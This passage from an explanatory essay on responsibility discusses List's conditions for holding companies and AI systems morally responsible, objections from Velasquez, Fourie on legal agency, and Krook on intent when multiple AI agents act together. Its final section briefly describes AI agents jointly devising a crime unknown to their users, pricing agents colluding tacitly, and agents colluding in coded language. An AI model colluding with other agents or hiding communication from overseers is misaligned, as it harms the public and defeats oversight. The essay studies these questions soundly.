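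- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
- Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

List thinks some companies already meet these conditions. They have ethics committees and compliance departments, and people can give them moral reasons and get reasons back. An AI system could in principle meet the conditions too, because none of them requires a brain. List suggests that we can think of an organised group as an AI system that runs on people instead of electronics. He does not claim that the AI systems of 2021 met the conditions, and he thinks it would be difficult to build one that did.

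The condition about knowledge matters most for the drug firm. The firm doesn't know that its reports mislead doctors, but it could have found out by asking a few of them. If it has a compliance department that could have acted on the answer, and managers who could have changed the reports' format, it may be fit to be held responsible. This applies equally to versions 1 and 3. So even if misleading doctors is only a side effect, the firm may be to blame for it, just as a driver who never checks his brakes is to blame for an accident he didn't want.

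That weakens one motive for ascribing the goal to the company. People may insist that a company *wanted* to do harm because they think it would otherwise go unpunished. On List's conditions, they can hold the company responsible without settling what it wanted. But we usually blame someone more for causing harm on purpose than through carelessness, so what the company wanted still affects how much blame it deserves.

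### Objections to List

One objection is that companies act only through people, so the responsibility must belong to those people. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, attributes the strongest version of this objection to Manuel Velasquez, who argues that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that only individuals literally have beliefs and purposes, because only they have conscious minds. We can treat a company *as if* it had beliefs and purposes, as the law often does, but we are then either drawing an analogy or laying down a rule.

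List replies that contributing to a group's action does not make the action one's own. A member is responsible only if she played a certain kind of part, such as knowingly carrying out the action, authorising it or designing the organisation. At the drug firm, the designer who lays out the front page plays none of these parts knowingly. The managers did design the bonus scheme, and should probably have thought harder about it. But List argues that they may still deserve much less blame than we would assign to one person who had done the whole thing.

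Velasquez could accept that there is a shortfall and still deny that anything is available to fill it, so List also needs his separate argument that group agents are real. He argues that we have a provisional reason to believe in whatever our best explanations require, and that economists and political scientists need to refer to the goals of firms and states. List treats our success in interpreting something as an agent as evidence that it is one, whereas Dennett holds that this success is what makes it one.

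Even if that argument works, it supports attributing to a firm only the goals needed to explain what it does. It would support saying that the drug firm aims to sell medicines, but not that it aims to mislead doctors.

Another objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons only because its employees can. List answers that it doesn't matter how the company does this, as long as the response takes place at the level of the company. But an AI system has no human members to provide this ability, so developers would have to build it in. They could write moral rules into the system, though such rules are hard to state, or train it on examples of good decisions, which makes it hard to check in advance how it will behave.

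List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, considers the related worry that a machine following a program can't be responsible because it isn't free. He holds that something has free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions, meaning that its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does. He thinks we should apply the same test to machines as to people, who are also made of parts that have no thoughts. Free will in this sense would still not meet his earlier conditions for responsibility, since an animal might have it without being able to make moral judgements.

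List suggests that if we can't build AI systems fit to be held responsible, their owners or operators should be strictly liable for any harm the systems do, even if nobody was at fault. This would give owners a reason to make their systems safer and to insure them. It would also let a court compensate a doctor's patients without deciding what anybody intended, although a careful owner might feel, with some justification, that she was paying for something she couldn't have prevented.

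Fourie thinks the debate has focused too much on moral agency. Companies can sign contracts and incur debts whether or not philosophers agree that they have a conscience, and the law could give an AI system a similar status. He classifies legal agency for an individual AI system as controversial, but thinks we can consider it without first showing that the system is a moral agent.

### Intent among several AI agents

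The law currently treats AI systems as software or property. They can't be guilty of a crime, so a court has to look for a guilty person behind them. Krook argues that when several agents are involved, there may be no such person.

He imagines a user who gives a task to an AI agent, which passes parts of it to other agents, which in turn hire people through online labour platforms. The whole task may amount to a crime although each part looks harmless. The people in one branch may know nothing about the others, as in a terrorist organisation divided into cells. The law calls someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime an *innocent agent*. In one old case, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders but not his wife.

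This principle depends on someone having known about the poison. If the user only wanted to make money and the agents came up with the crime between them, everyone involved may be as unaware of it as Saunders's wife was of the poison. The developer can say that there were too many possible interactions to foresee, and if the agents came from several companies, it is hard to single out one developer. Responsibility can be similarly hard to assign when several users each give the same agent some of its instructions. Krook thinks that a user who knew only part of the scheme should normally answer only for that part, unless he could have foreseen the rest.

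The drug firm's employees are innocent agents too, and there is no Saunders.

Krook says, based on imaginary cases, that intent within groups of AI agents would be difficult to uncover. The difficulty will probably vary. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators had more written evidence of what the agents were trying to do than the police have about most gangs, but they had no one whom the law could treat as having the intention. In other cases, evidence of intent may be hard to find or interpret, for instance if pricing agents keep prices high without exchanging messages, or if agents collude in coded language.

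Krook doubts that making the agents themselves criminally liable would help. If a court punished one copy of a model, the user could start another, but punishing the whole model would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. He would rather hold people responsible, with strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where their systems cause serious harm to the public.

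Some laws already work roughly this way. Australia's general ban on misleading conduct in trade, for example, applies even if no one intended to mislead. Under a law like that, a regulator could take action against the drug firm in all three versions once she had shown that the reports were likely to mislead doctors. She would need to know the firm's aim only to decide how heavily to punish it, or to predict what it would do after she banned the format.
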